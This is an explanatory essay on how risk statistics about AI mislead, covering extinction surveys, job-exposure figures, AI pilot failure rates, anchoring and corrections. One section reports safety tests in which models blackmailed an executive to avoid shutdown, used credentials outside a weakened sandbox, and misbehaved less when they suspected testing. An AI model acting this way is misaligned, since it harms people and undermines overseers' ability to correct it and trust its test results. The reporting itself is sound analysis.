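Suppose every AI researcher in the world answered a survey honestly, and half of them gave extinction a 10% chance. With no sampling error or non-response, we would know exactly what researchers believed, but not whether 10% was right. Asking more people measures opinion more precisely, but it corrects mistakes only if they point in different directions. If most researchers share a mistaken assumption, their average will reflect it.

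It is also unclear whose opinion to use. Grace and her co-authors cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting shorter-term events, gave 0.38%, but neither group has a record of predicting extinctions.

The main weakness of the aeroplane comparison is that the survey's 10% isn't a crash rate. Giansiracusa (2023), a mathematician, called the comparison "wildly misleading" because flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while estimates of an AI apocalypse are "just made-up numbers". Sundin added that nobody had built the aeroplane yet, and compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. But a passenger whose engineers were worried and had no data would still have a good reason to stay on the ground. AI Impacts argues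 more modestly that its survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the evidence supports that.

Individual estimates can also be misread when their time frames differ. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. It compares this with AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, but mentions no deadline for his figure. A 10% chance within ten years is a much more urgent warning than a 10% chance at some point in the future, and the AI Impacts question was closer to the second.

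### Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour

Safety tests do produce frequencies, because researchers can run a scenario many times and count what the model does. In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known test, a model handling an invented company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

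The researchers had built the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid being shut down, and they knew of no such case in real use. The 96% applies to situations that combine a threat to the model, a damaging secret and the means to exploit it. As with the 83.5% for Usenet's picture groups, the overall rate depends on how common such situations are, and nobody knows what share of ordinary sessions they make up. If they made up one in 10 million, and blackmail never happened otherwise, the rate in ordinary use would be about one in 10 million, which would still mean about 96 attempts a day across a billion daily sessions.

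When testers provoke a failure, they show that a model can behave badly, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Car crash tests have the same limit. They can't measure how often cars crash on the road, because the testers cause every crash, but they do show what happens in a crash and which designs do better. Similarly, running the same scenario on several models, or on one model before and after a change in training, can show which is safer under those conditions.

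Low rates in safety tests can mislead too. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a developer's safety report on a new model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing, the model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

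Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a version of the 2025 blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. The runs could have differed in other ways, so the model's belief may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a model could misbehave much less often in a test it recognises than when it thinks the stakes are real.

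A low rate per scenario can also produce a high overall risk. If an agent had a 3.1% chance of escaping at each of 50 independent opportunities, the chance of at least one escape would be 79%. And no rate covers kinds of misbehaviour that the testers didn't think of.

### Exposed jobs and lost jobs

Figures for jobs "at risk" from automation usually describe what machines could do, but readers take them for forecasts of unemployment. The most famous comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which put 47% of American jobs at high risk of computerisation. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, given enough data. A statistical model then scored 702 occupations, using these judgements and descriptions of the skills each job requires. "High risk" meant a score above 70%.

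Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, which also depends on wages, the cost of the machines, the law and whether customers want to deal with a person. Many headlines nevertheless announced that robots would take nearly half of all jobs within 20 years. The two researchers had encouraged this a little by writing that the jobs might be automatable within "a decade or two".

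The result also depends heavily on whether the researcher scores occupations or individual jobs. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used a survey of individual workers' tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of the clerks in this survey could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Using the same 70% cut-off as Frey and Osborne, Arntz and her co-authors found that 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

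*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) later scored tasks for exposure to language models. It counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra and colleagues at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025) estimates the share of American wages paid for skills that AI systems can already perform.

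| Study | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 47% | US jobs in occupations that scored above 70% |
| Arntz and colleagues | 9% | US jobs that scored above 70%, based on workers' own tasks |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 80% | US workers with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 19% | US workers with at least half of their tasks exposed |
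| Chopra and colleagues | 11.7% | The value of US wages |

A CNBC headline about the last figure said that AI "can already replace 11.7% of U.S. workforce", but the figure is a share of wages, not workers. If AI could do 12% of each person's work in a company of 100 equally paid people, that work would account for 12% of the wage bill, but AI could not do anyone's whole job. The company might dismiss 12 people and share out the rest of their work, or it might keep everyone and produce more. Chopra and his co-authors warned that their index measures technical exposure and does not predict job losses.

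Employment records are a better guide to what has happened so far. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found no discernible disruption of the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compared chatbot users with non-users in exposed occupations in Denmark, and found almost no effect on earnings or hours.

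But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from a large American payroll company, did find a drop among the youngest workers. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Such a drop may barely change total employment. If these workers were 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall would reduce the total by only about 0.3%. Economists disagree about how much of the fall was due to AI, since higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies hit some of the same jobs. All three studies rely on data from 2025 or before, when AI agents could do much less than they can now, so they don't show what has happened to jobs in 2026.

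### Did 95% of AI pilots fail?

In August 2025 Fortune reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, a much-repeated figure that made AI look nearly useless to businesses. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), the report Fortune cited from a project at MIT, drew on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of about 300 public AI projects.

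| Share of organisations | General chatbots | Tools built for a particular task |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Succeeded | 40% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell, including the 80% that had never piloted a task-specific tool. Of the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded (5% of all organisations). The same calculation gives a success rate of 80% for general chatbots. Counting organisations that never ran a pilot as failures is the same mistake Sundin made when he counted researchers who had never seen a question as having failed to answer it.

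Even a failure rate of 75% would need qualifying. The authors counted a task-specific tool as a success only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profits, so a tool that saved everyone a few minutes a day might not meet that standard. They also wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return", which their own table doesn't support, so Fortune isn't solely to blame. They described employees at most companies using personal chatbot accounts for work, a benefit that would not appear in the results of any official pilot.

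## How a figure anchors judgement and what correction changes

Suppose a manager read in 2025 that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail, and then had to guess how likely her own pilot was to fail. She would probably start from 95% and lower it a little because her staff were good. She might well stop before she reached 75%, the failure rate for specialised tools implied by a table in the report behind the 95% figure. Psychologists call this pull towards a number someone has already seen "anchoring".

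### The wheel of fortune

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw the number 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw 65 gave 45%. The anchors differed by 55 points and the median estimates by 20, so about 36% of the gap carried over into the answers. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

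An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 but only 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then did not raise the result enough.

This second kind of anchoring can lead people to underestimate a danger. A nuclear reactor or a human body can break down if any essential part fails. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the low chance that one part fails and don't adjust it enough for the number of parts. If each of 100 independent parts has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%.

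Psychologists have proposed two main explanations of anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards more plausible values, and stop at the first one that seems acceptable. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack later suggested that the anchor affects what people remember. Someone who considers whether the answer could be 65% recalls facts that would fit 65%, such as the names of many African countries, and bases an estimate on them.

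Neither explanation has done well in recent tests. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce a central finding for the memory account. The adjustment account implies that people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants. In one of them, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints that were about half or double the true length. The high hints produced estimates that were 1,567 km longer on average, but a time limit of about two minutes did not significantly strengthen the effect. (The hurried participants didn't report feeling more time pressure than the others, so this was a weak test on its own.)

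*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) offers another explanation, that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. In one of its seven studies, participants were less likely to move at least six units from the anchor when the limit was six than when it was 15.

Readers also anchor on published statistics because they treat them as clues to the true figure, assuming that a newspaper or a government wouldn't print a number that was wildly wrong. This is sensible when the publisher is usually right.

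### Fifty thousand road deaths or a thousand electrocutions

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found what looks like anchoring in estimates of risk. For their third experiment, they recruited 74 people through an Oregon campus newspaper and gave them a list of 41 causes of death. They told 40 of the participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were close to the official ones. Each person then estimated the yearly deaths from the other 40 causes.

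The researchers dropped three people whose estimates added up to more than 50 million deaths, and one in the electrocution group whose answers were nearly all below 100. That left 39 and 31 people. The averages below are geometric means, which a few enormous answers can't dominate.

| Cause | Official yearly deaths | Estimate by road-death group | Estimate by electrocution group | Ratio of estimates |
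|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 | 4.3 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 | 2.0 |
| Electrocution | 1,025 | 586 | (told 1,000) | |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 | 2.3 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 | 2,918 | 1.3 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 2.3 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | 2.1 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 55,350 | (told 50,000) | 33,884 | |
| All cancers | 328,000 | 47,523 | 43,772 | 1.1 |
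| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 | 1.2 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote that the road-death group's average estimates were higher for 34 of the 41 causes, although their table seems to show 36. One anchor was 50 times the other, but the estimates for the typical cause differed only by a factor of about two. The gap was widest for rare causes and almost disappeared for cancer and heart disease.

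The two groups' averages had a correlation of .98 (on a logarithmic scale), where 1 would be a perfect match. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the causes ranged from a couple of deaths a year to more than a million, and anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than lightning will get much of the order right.

A second comparison is better evidence that the groups saw the risks similarly. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's estimates and measured how far each cause lay above or below it. The two groups' deviations correlated at .91, so both overrated and underrated largely the same causes. For example, both thought that fires killed more people than diabetes, when diabetes killed about five times as many.

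An anchor can therefore raise or lower all of people's estimates while leaving their ranking nearly the same. A health department using these estimates would probably choose the same cause of death to tackle first whichever group they came from, but it might spend twice as much on preventing homicide with one group's estimates as with the other's.

This finding about rankings is reassuring only up to a point, because Lichtenstein and colleagues gave each group a true figure for one cause and then looked mainly at the others. If they had told people that electrocution killed 50,000 Americans a year, people would surely have ranked it higher. Most dubious statistics are like that false figure, because they exaggerate or minimise the risk that people are arguing about.

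The researchers wrote only that the difference between the groups "may be due to" anchoring. Every group saw a number before giving estimates, so the experiment can't show which group's estimates shifted. The anchors were also useful information. Someone who learns how many people die on the roads knows roughly how large a well-known cause of death can be, and it would be reasonable to use that knowledge.

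### Which numbers work as anchors

Anchoring is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants in several countries, asking about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born in the United States each day. The effect appeared in every group for every question.

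The average estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.) These effects are very large, but part of them is almost automatic because the researchers told people that the true value was above the low anchor or below the high one. For example, someone who has just learned that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco won't answer 1,000.

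*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a smaller average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a person who saw the high anchor would give a higher estimate than a person who saw the low one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if anchors had no effect. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so this average is a poor guide to any particular case.

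The anchoring effect was weaker or absent when the number was random, when it measured something different from the quantity people had to estimate, or when it merely happened to be in view, like the number on a footballer's shirt. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of research, found that 73% of published tests of such incidental anchors reported a significant effect. But the pattern of the results suggested that only about 6% of tests would do so if researchers published every attempt, close to the 5% expected by chance. A large number in an unrelated news story is therefore unlikely to change how people judge a risk.

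Implausible anchors have given less consistent results. In *What have I just done?*, even extreme and nonsensical numbers shifted people's estimates of how many stairs they had just climbed. But *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, describes a new experiment with 1,968 people in which the strength of the effect depended on how extreme the anchor was and how much people knew. This is a concern for anyone who uses statistics about new technologies, because hardly anyone has independent knowledge of them.

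Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. In a study by Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler, described in *Anchoring effect*, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience considered a criminal case along with a demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison. The demand came from a computer science student with no legal expertise, but judges given the higher one still imposed sentences almost eight months longer. That is a little over a third of the 22-month gap between the demands, much like the result with the wheel of fortune.

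Comparing a high anchor with a low one overstates the effect of a single figure. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis of legal decisions in which the average effect was 0.91 standard deviations in studies without a control group and 0.58 in studies with one. The studies with a control group are closer to what happens when a newspaper prints a bad figure, since the alternative is usually no figure. Even 0.58 may be too high, because researchers may not have published some studies that found no effect.

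### Large numerators and familiar claims

Two other effects can make a bad figure more persuasive even when nobody has to make an estimate. One is denominator neglect, which means losing sight of the total. In 1994 the psychologists Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people a dollar for drawing a red jelly bean from either of two bowls. The small bowl held one red bean among 10, and the large bowl held, for example, seven among 100. Many people chose the large bowl, saying they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

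In 1997, Kimihiko Yamagishi found a similar effect with death rates. People rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 of every 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice the first. Campaigners can exploit this by quoting a total in the hundreds of thousands, and a company can do so by saying that its product failed "only" 12 times.

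Repetition alone can also make a statement seem more true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and ratings rose for both true and false statements. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated the effect at about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

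Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repeating a false statement made it seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. For example, people who knew what a kilt was still found it more believable that the skirt Scotsmen wear is called a "sari" when the statement was repeated. In 2020, Nadia Brashier and colleagues found that repetition no longer had this effect if people judged a statement's accuracy when they first read it and had the knowledge to do so.

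That defence would have done little for most people who read in 1999 that the Internet used 8% of American electricity, because they had no idea what the right figure was. Similar claims kept appearing for the next three years.

### What a correction removes

False information can still affect how people reason after it has been corrected, which is called the continued influence effect. In the standard demonstration, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert used in 1994, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reports that paint cans and gas cylinders were in a cupboard, and a later one says that the cupboard was empty. When asked why there was so much smoke, many people still mention the paint, even though they remember the correction.

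Johnson and Seifert also found that people mentioned the paint much less when the correction came with evidence of another cause, arson. People seem to have preferred a discredited explanation for the fire to having no explanation.

Researchers disagree about how much false belief survives correction. Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy combined 65 studies in 2018 and found that corrections reduced belief in misinformation by the equivalent of about 0.75 standard deviations. In a separate meta-analysis of 32 studies, Walter and Riva Tukachinsky compared people who had read misinformation and its correction with people who had read neither, and found a remaining difference of only about 0.1 standard deviations. But in 2017, Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues had estimated that difference at between 0.75 and 1.06, using experiments from just eight research reports. The larger set of studies is probably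 the better guide, but the estimates differ about tenfold, so no single one is very reliable.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and did not find any issue on which correcting a false belief strengthened it. For some years, many people had believed that corrections did more harm than good. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported a "backfire effect" among American conservatives, who became more likely to think that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not. Backfire may still happen in narrower circumstances. Merhout (2019), in *Consequences and Corrections of Misperceptions in Intergroup Relations*, concluded that corrections about immigrants generally worked, but risked backfiring among people who strongly identified with a group whose status depended on the false belief.

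Some fact-checkers avoided repeating a false claim because they feared that making it more familiar would backfire. In a 2017 experiment by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, corrections that repeated the myth worked better than those that didn't, which suggests the fear was unnecessary. Readers have to know which claim is wrong. A more serious problem is that the benefit fades. John Carey and colleagues found in 2022 that fact-checks improved beliefs about COVID-19, but for no more than a few weeks.

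When the false claim is a number, the obvious replacement is a better number, which fills the gap left by the old one and can itself serve as an anchor. Hao's corrected passage about the Chilean data centre supplied one. MIT Sloan withdrew the ransomware paper without offering another estimate, and NCMEC broke down its AI-related reports only eight months after the first headlines. When no better number exists, a correction can explain what the old figure actually counted, which at least gives readers a reason to stop using it.

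### Correct numbers and unchanged opinions

People can accept a corrected number and still keep the opinion they seemed to base on the wrong one. The most thorough evidence is about immigration. In one study, Americans estimated on average that 28% of the population had been born abroad, when the true figure was 12%. If the exaggerated number caused hostility to immigration, learning the true one should reduce it.

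The political scientists Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin tested this in seven experiments over 11 years, published as *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019). Some participants learned the true percentage before giving their views, and others did not. The information changed beliefs about the number but did not consistently change attitudes to immigration. Sides writes on the politics site Good Authority that in one experiment estimates fell by six points among people who simply saw the correct figure, and by 11 among those whose own guess was explicitly corrected.

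An earlier draft by Hopkins and colleagues (2016) gives details of four of these experiments. Participants rated whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (many more) to 5 (many fewer). The table compares people who learned the true percentage with people who only guessed it.

| Survey | How people learned the figure | Change in support for restriction | Standard error |
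|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | After guessing | +0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2008 | Without guessing | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2010, first | Without guessing | +0.23 | 0.11 |
| 2010, second | Without guessing | +0.04 | 0.10 |

Taken alone, the 2008 result suggests that correct numbers make people more welcoming, but the 2006 result suggests the reverse. Hopkins and colleagues wondered at first whether explicit correction had caused a backlash, but when they tested this in 2010 they found no clear pattern. Across the two surveys from that year combined, the information increased support for restriction by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.07. This is compatible with no effect, but not with much of the softening we would expect if numbers drove opinions. For comparison, four extra years of education were associated with a fall of 0.46 in support for restriction.

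The correction also did not work better on people whose guesses had been further from the true figure. Those who had guessed between 20% and 35% became slightly more hostile after learning it, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Telling people the share of immigrants in their own postcode area made no detectable difference either.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the exaggerated estimates may result from people's attitudes rather than cause them. Someone who dislikes immigration and doesn't know the percentage may choose a high number because it fits that dislike. In that case, correcting the number would not change the dislike.

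Later experiments elsewhere and with other facts have mostly agreed:

- Jørgensen and Osmundsen (2020), in *Correcting Citizens’ Misperceptions about non-Western Immigrants*, gave Danes the correct figures for immigrants' numbers, crime or dependence on welfare. People updated their beliefs but reinterpreted the facts selectively, and their policy preferences stayed the same.
- Griaznova, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Between Numbers and Perceptions*, told some of 2,000 Italians what share of newborn children had a foreign parent, and told others how fast it had grown. Attitudes mostly did not change, and in a few cases, they moved in the opposite direction to the one the researchers expected.
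- Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, corrected Americans' beliefs about how many Mexican immigrants use welfare. They found tentative signs that people who had been wrong changed their minds about how much welfare use was acceptable.

Corrections do sometimes change attitudes. Griaznova and colleagues describe an American experiment by Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal in which corrective facts improved the attitudes of people who had started with negative views. According to Sides, the facts covered how many immigrants there were, how well they were doing economically and how well they were learning English. In Germany, accurate information reduced people's worries about the cost of welfare for immigrants but did little for their worries about jobs. The type of fact seems to matter, since learning what percentage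 of the population are immigrants gives a worker who fears for her job no reason to think it is safe.

Correcting people's facts may not change their opinions on subjects other than immigration either, though people may hold looser opinions about a technology they first heard of last year than about a subject as old and bitter as immigration. In his 2016 speech to the Republican convention, Donald Trump suggested that crime was rising sharply. When Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people official figures for the long decline in crime, Trump's supporters became more accurate about crime but did not change their opinion of him. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) reported in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* that correcting Americans' false beliefs about the other party had less consistent effects than other researchers had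 hoped.

### From the laboratory to a public debate

These experiments support parts of the claim that one false number anchors the public, repetition makes it credible, and no correction can undo the damage, but they don't show that a bad figure decides what a country does.

In a typical anchoring experiment, people see one number, know little about the subject, and answer within minutes. A reader who sees a statistic about AI for the first time is in a similar position, and will probably misjudge the size of the problem. But a public debate lasts for months and usually includes rival figures and people with an interest in attacking each one. The studies described here provide little evidence about how much an anchor still affects judgement under those conditions.

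A figure's influence also depends on the kind of answer people are asked to give. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* describes a 2019 study by Lalot and colleagues, in which Swiss students saw a high or a low proposal for the number of immigrants to admit. The proposal shifted the number they thought right, whatever their politics. This looks like the opposite of what Hopkins and colleagues found, but the Swiss students had to answer with a number of people. The Americans in Hopkins and colleagues' study gave an opinion on a scale from "increased a lot" to "decreased a lot", so they did not have to convert a population percentage into anything.

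A figure may appear throughout a debate without having changed many minds, because people who already want a law look for numbers to support it. The US Senate approved the Communications Decency Act before Time published the 83.5% figure, so the published figure can't explain that vote.

Some bad figures cause errors without biasing the reader's judgement. Any error in de Vries's projection of AI's electricity use passed into the water projection that Li and colleagues based on it, and the bank that cited $50 billion in losses from power problems copied the figure. In these cases, a correction helps only if somebody redoes the calculation.

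Anchoring is most likely to affect policy when the decision is itself a number. An official who has to set a fine or a safety budget after seeing only one estimate of the harm is in much the same position as a judge who has just read a demand for a 34-month sentence.

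## How dread, novelty and media attention select figures

Most published risk figures never become well known enough to anchor many people's judgments. Those that do may spread because they describe hazards that people find frightening, unfamiliar or newsworthy. The research behind this idea began as an attempt to explain why people tolerate some dangerous activities but object to others that kill far fewer people.

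### What makes a risk seem acceptable

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident and economic records to work out how much risk Americans accepted in return for various benefits. He concluded that people accept risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, that are about 1,000 times as large as those they accept from involuntary activities with similar benefits. His method assumes that people know the risks they run and have real alternatives. A miner who takes a dangerous job because there is no other work in town, for example, hasn't shown that he finds the danger acceptable.

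For a study published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues recruited 76 people in Oregon, mostly members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. The participants judged the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and then rated each one on nine scales.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they had recruited online in 2013. These are their average ratings for four of the 30 items, on scales from 1 to 7:

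| What a high rating means | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People don't choose the risk | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| The harm comes later | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| The people exposed don't know the risk | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Science doesn't know the risk | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Skill or care can prevent harm | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| The risk is old and familiar | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
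| It kills many people at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| People dread it | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| An accident or illness would be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

Of the 30 items, participants rated nuclear power the most dreaded, the least voluntary and the hardest to control. They dreaded X-rays, which also involve radiation, less than half as much.

Nine ratings for each hazard are hard to compare, so researchers use factor analysis, which finds groups of scales that rise and fall together and combines each group into a single score. In the 2013 data, the hazards that people dreaded most also tended to be those they thought were fatal (a correlation of 0.75) and could kill many people at once (0.68). Hazards rated as poorly understood by the people exposed also tended to be rated as newer (0.86) and as causing harm later (0.77). Ratings of whether a hazard could kill many people at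 once were almost uncorrelated with ratings of how well the people exposed understood it (−0.09).

Summarising the ratings therefore takes two scores. Dread risk is how catastrophic and uncontrollable a hazard seems, and unknown risk is how new, unseen and poorly understood it seems. Plotting one against the other gives a map of hazards.

Slovic brought this work together for policymakers in *Perception of risk* (1987). On his map of 81 hazards, nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored high on both dread and unknown risk. Microwave ovens scored high on unknown risk but low on dread, handguns were the reverse, and bicycles scored low on both. When League members ranked 30 hazards by overall risk, they put nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while a group of risk experts put nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of yearly deaths,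 while the public's followed dread.

### How well the two dimensions have lasted

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the order of perceived risks had changed little in 35 years. Their participants' ranking of the 30 items correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, and the same two factors summarised the nine scales. The content of the factors had shifted somewhat, since involuntary risks were grouped with unknown ones in 1978 but contributed more to dread in 2013.

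In the original 1978 study, people most wanted to reduce the risks they thought were largest, but in 2013 there was no significant link between how large a risk seemed and how much people wanted to reduce it. The 2013 participants rated handguns the riskiest of all, yet seemed content to leave that risk as it was. However, the published table also shows them wanting skiing to be about 12 times safer, which is odd enough to suggest that some of its rows are mislabelled.

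The dimensions also describe averages, which hide a lot of disagreement. Agreement about risk was 0.37 in 2013, down from 0.50 among the League members, on a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (identical rankings of the hazards). The nine ratings also don't always divide into dread and unknown risk, as *Public health crisis as a stress test* found in surveys of Americans about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them.

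### Where people place AI

AI is newer than nearly everything on Slovic's map, and some people think it could be catastrophic, so one would expect it to score high on both dread and unknown risk. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues tested this in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In April 2025, they had 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, rate seven digital hazards, including malware (harmful software), phishing, identity theft and generative AI. Only generative AI scored high on both.

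Yet when the same workers rated how risky each hazard was overall, generative AI and ordinary web browsing came last. This may be partly because of how Carbone and colleagues described the hazards. They described phishing and identity theft as things that cybercriminals do to people, but generative AI as technology that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example, so the workers were comparing crimes with a tool. If the description of AI had mentioned cloned voices used for fraud, they might well have rated it as riskier.

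Perceived overall riskiness rose with dread for all seven hazards but was only weakly linked to unknown risk. This evidence suggests that novelty makes people uncertain about AI but does little to make them think it is dangerous. One study of seven hazards in one country can't establish this, and an IT company funded the research and employed one of the four researchers.

*A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes a German survey in which about 1,100 people assessed 71 statements about what AI might do. Their overall opinion of each possibility depended more on how useful they thought it would be than on how risky. Readers' own experience of using AI can therefore weaken the effect of a frightening figure about it.

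Some critics fear that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this by showing different kinds of stories about AI to more than 10,000 participants. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, the stories about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but participants still worried more about present problems such as bias and disinformation. The University of Zurich, where Gilardi works, announced in April 2025 that even participants who read the apocalyptic warnings remained aware of present harms. These results suggest that the warnings don't distract readers, but the experiments did not test whether newspaper editors, who have limited space, drop one subject to cover the other.

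### Does the news make dramatic deaths seem common?

The best-known account of how media attention distorts people's sense of risk comes from a 1978 study of causes of death by Lichtenstein and her team. Participants seemed to overestimate how often people die from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and to underestimate deaths from quieter ones, such as diabetes and stroke.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, connected these errors to the news. Two American newspapers printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. After controlling for the true number of deaths, people's estimates correlated with the number of deaths each paper reported, at 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues warned that this did not prove newspapers had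 distorted people's views, since editors may also print what readers already care about.

Later writers were less careful. Kahneman wrote in 2011 that media coverage distorts people's estimates of how common different causes of death are, and the journalist Dan Gardner called the pattern "one of the most consistent findings of risk perception research". Pachur points out in *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024) that nearly all of this confidence rested on the 1978 study, which included no statistical test of whether people misjudged dramatic and quiet deaths differently. Repeated citation had made the claim seem better supported than it was, a pattern known as the Woozle effect.

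Pachur searched 816 articles for studies that had used at least half of the causes of death in the original study and had measured both people's estimates and media coverage. He found two, with 45 participants in Germany and 85 in Switzerland, and analysed them together with the 74 Americans in the original study. He compared each cause's rank in the official statistics with its rank in media coverage and in people's estimates, then checked whether 22 dramatic causes had moved up from their official ranks more than 17 undramatic ones.

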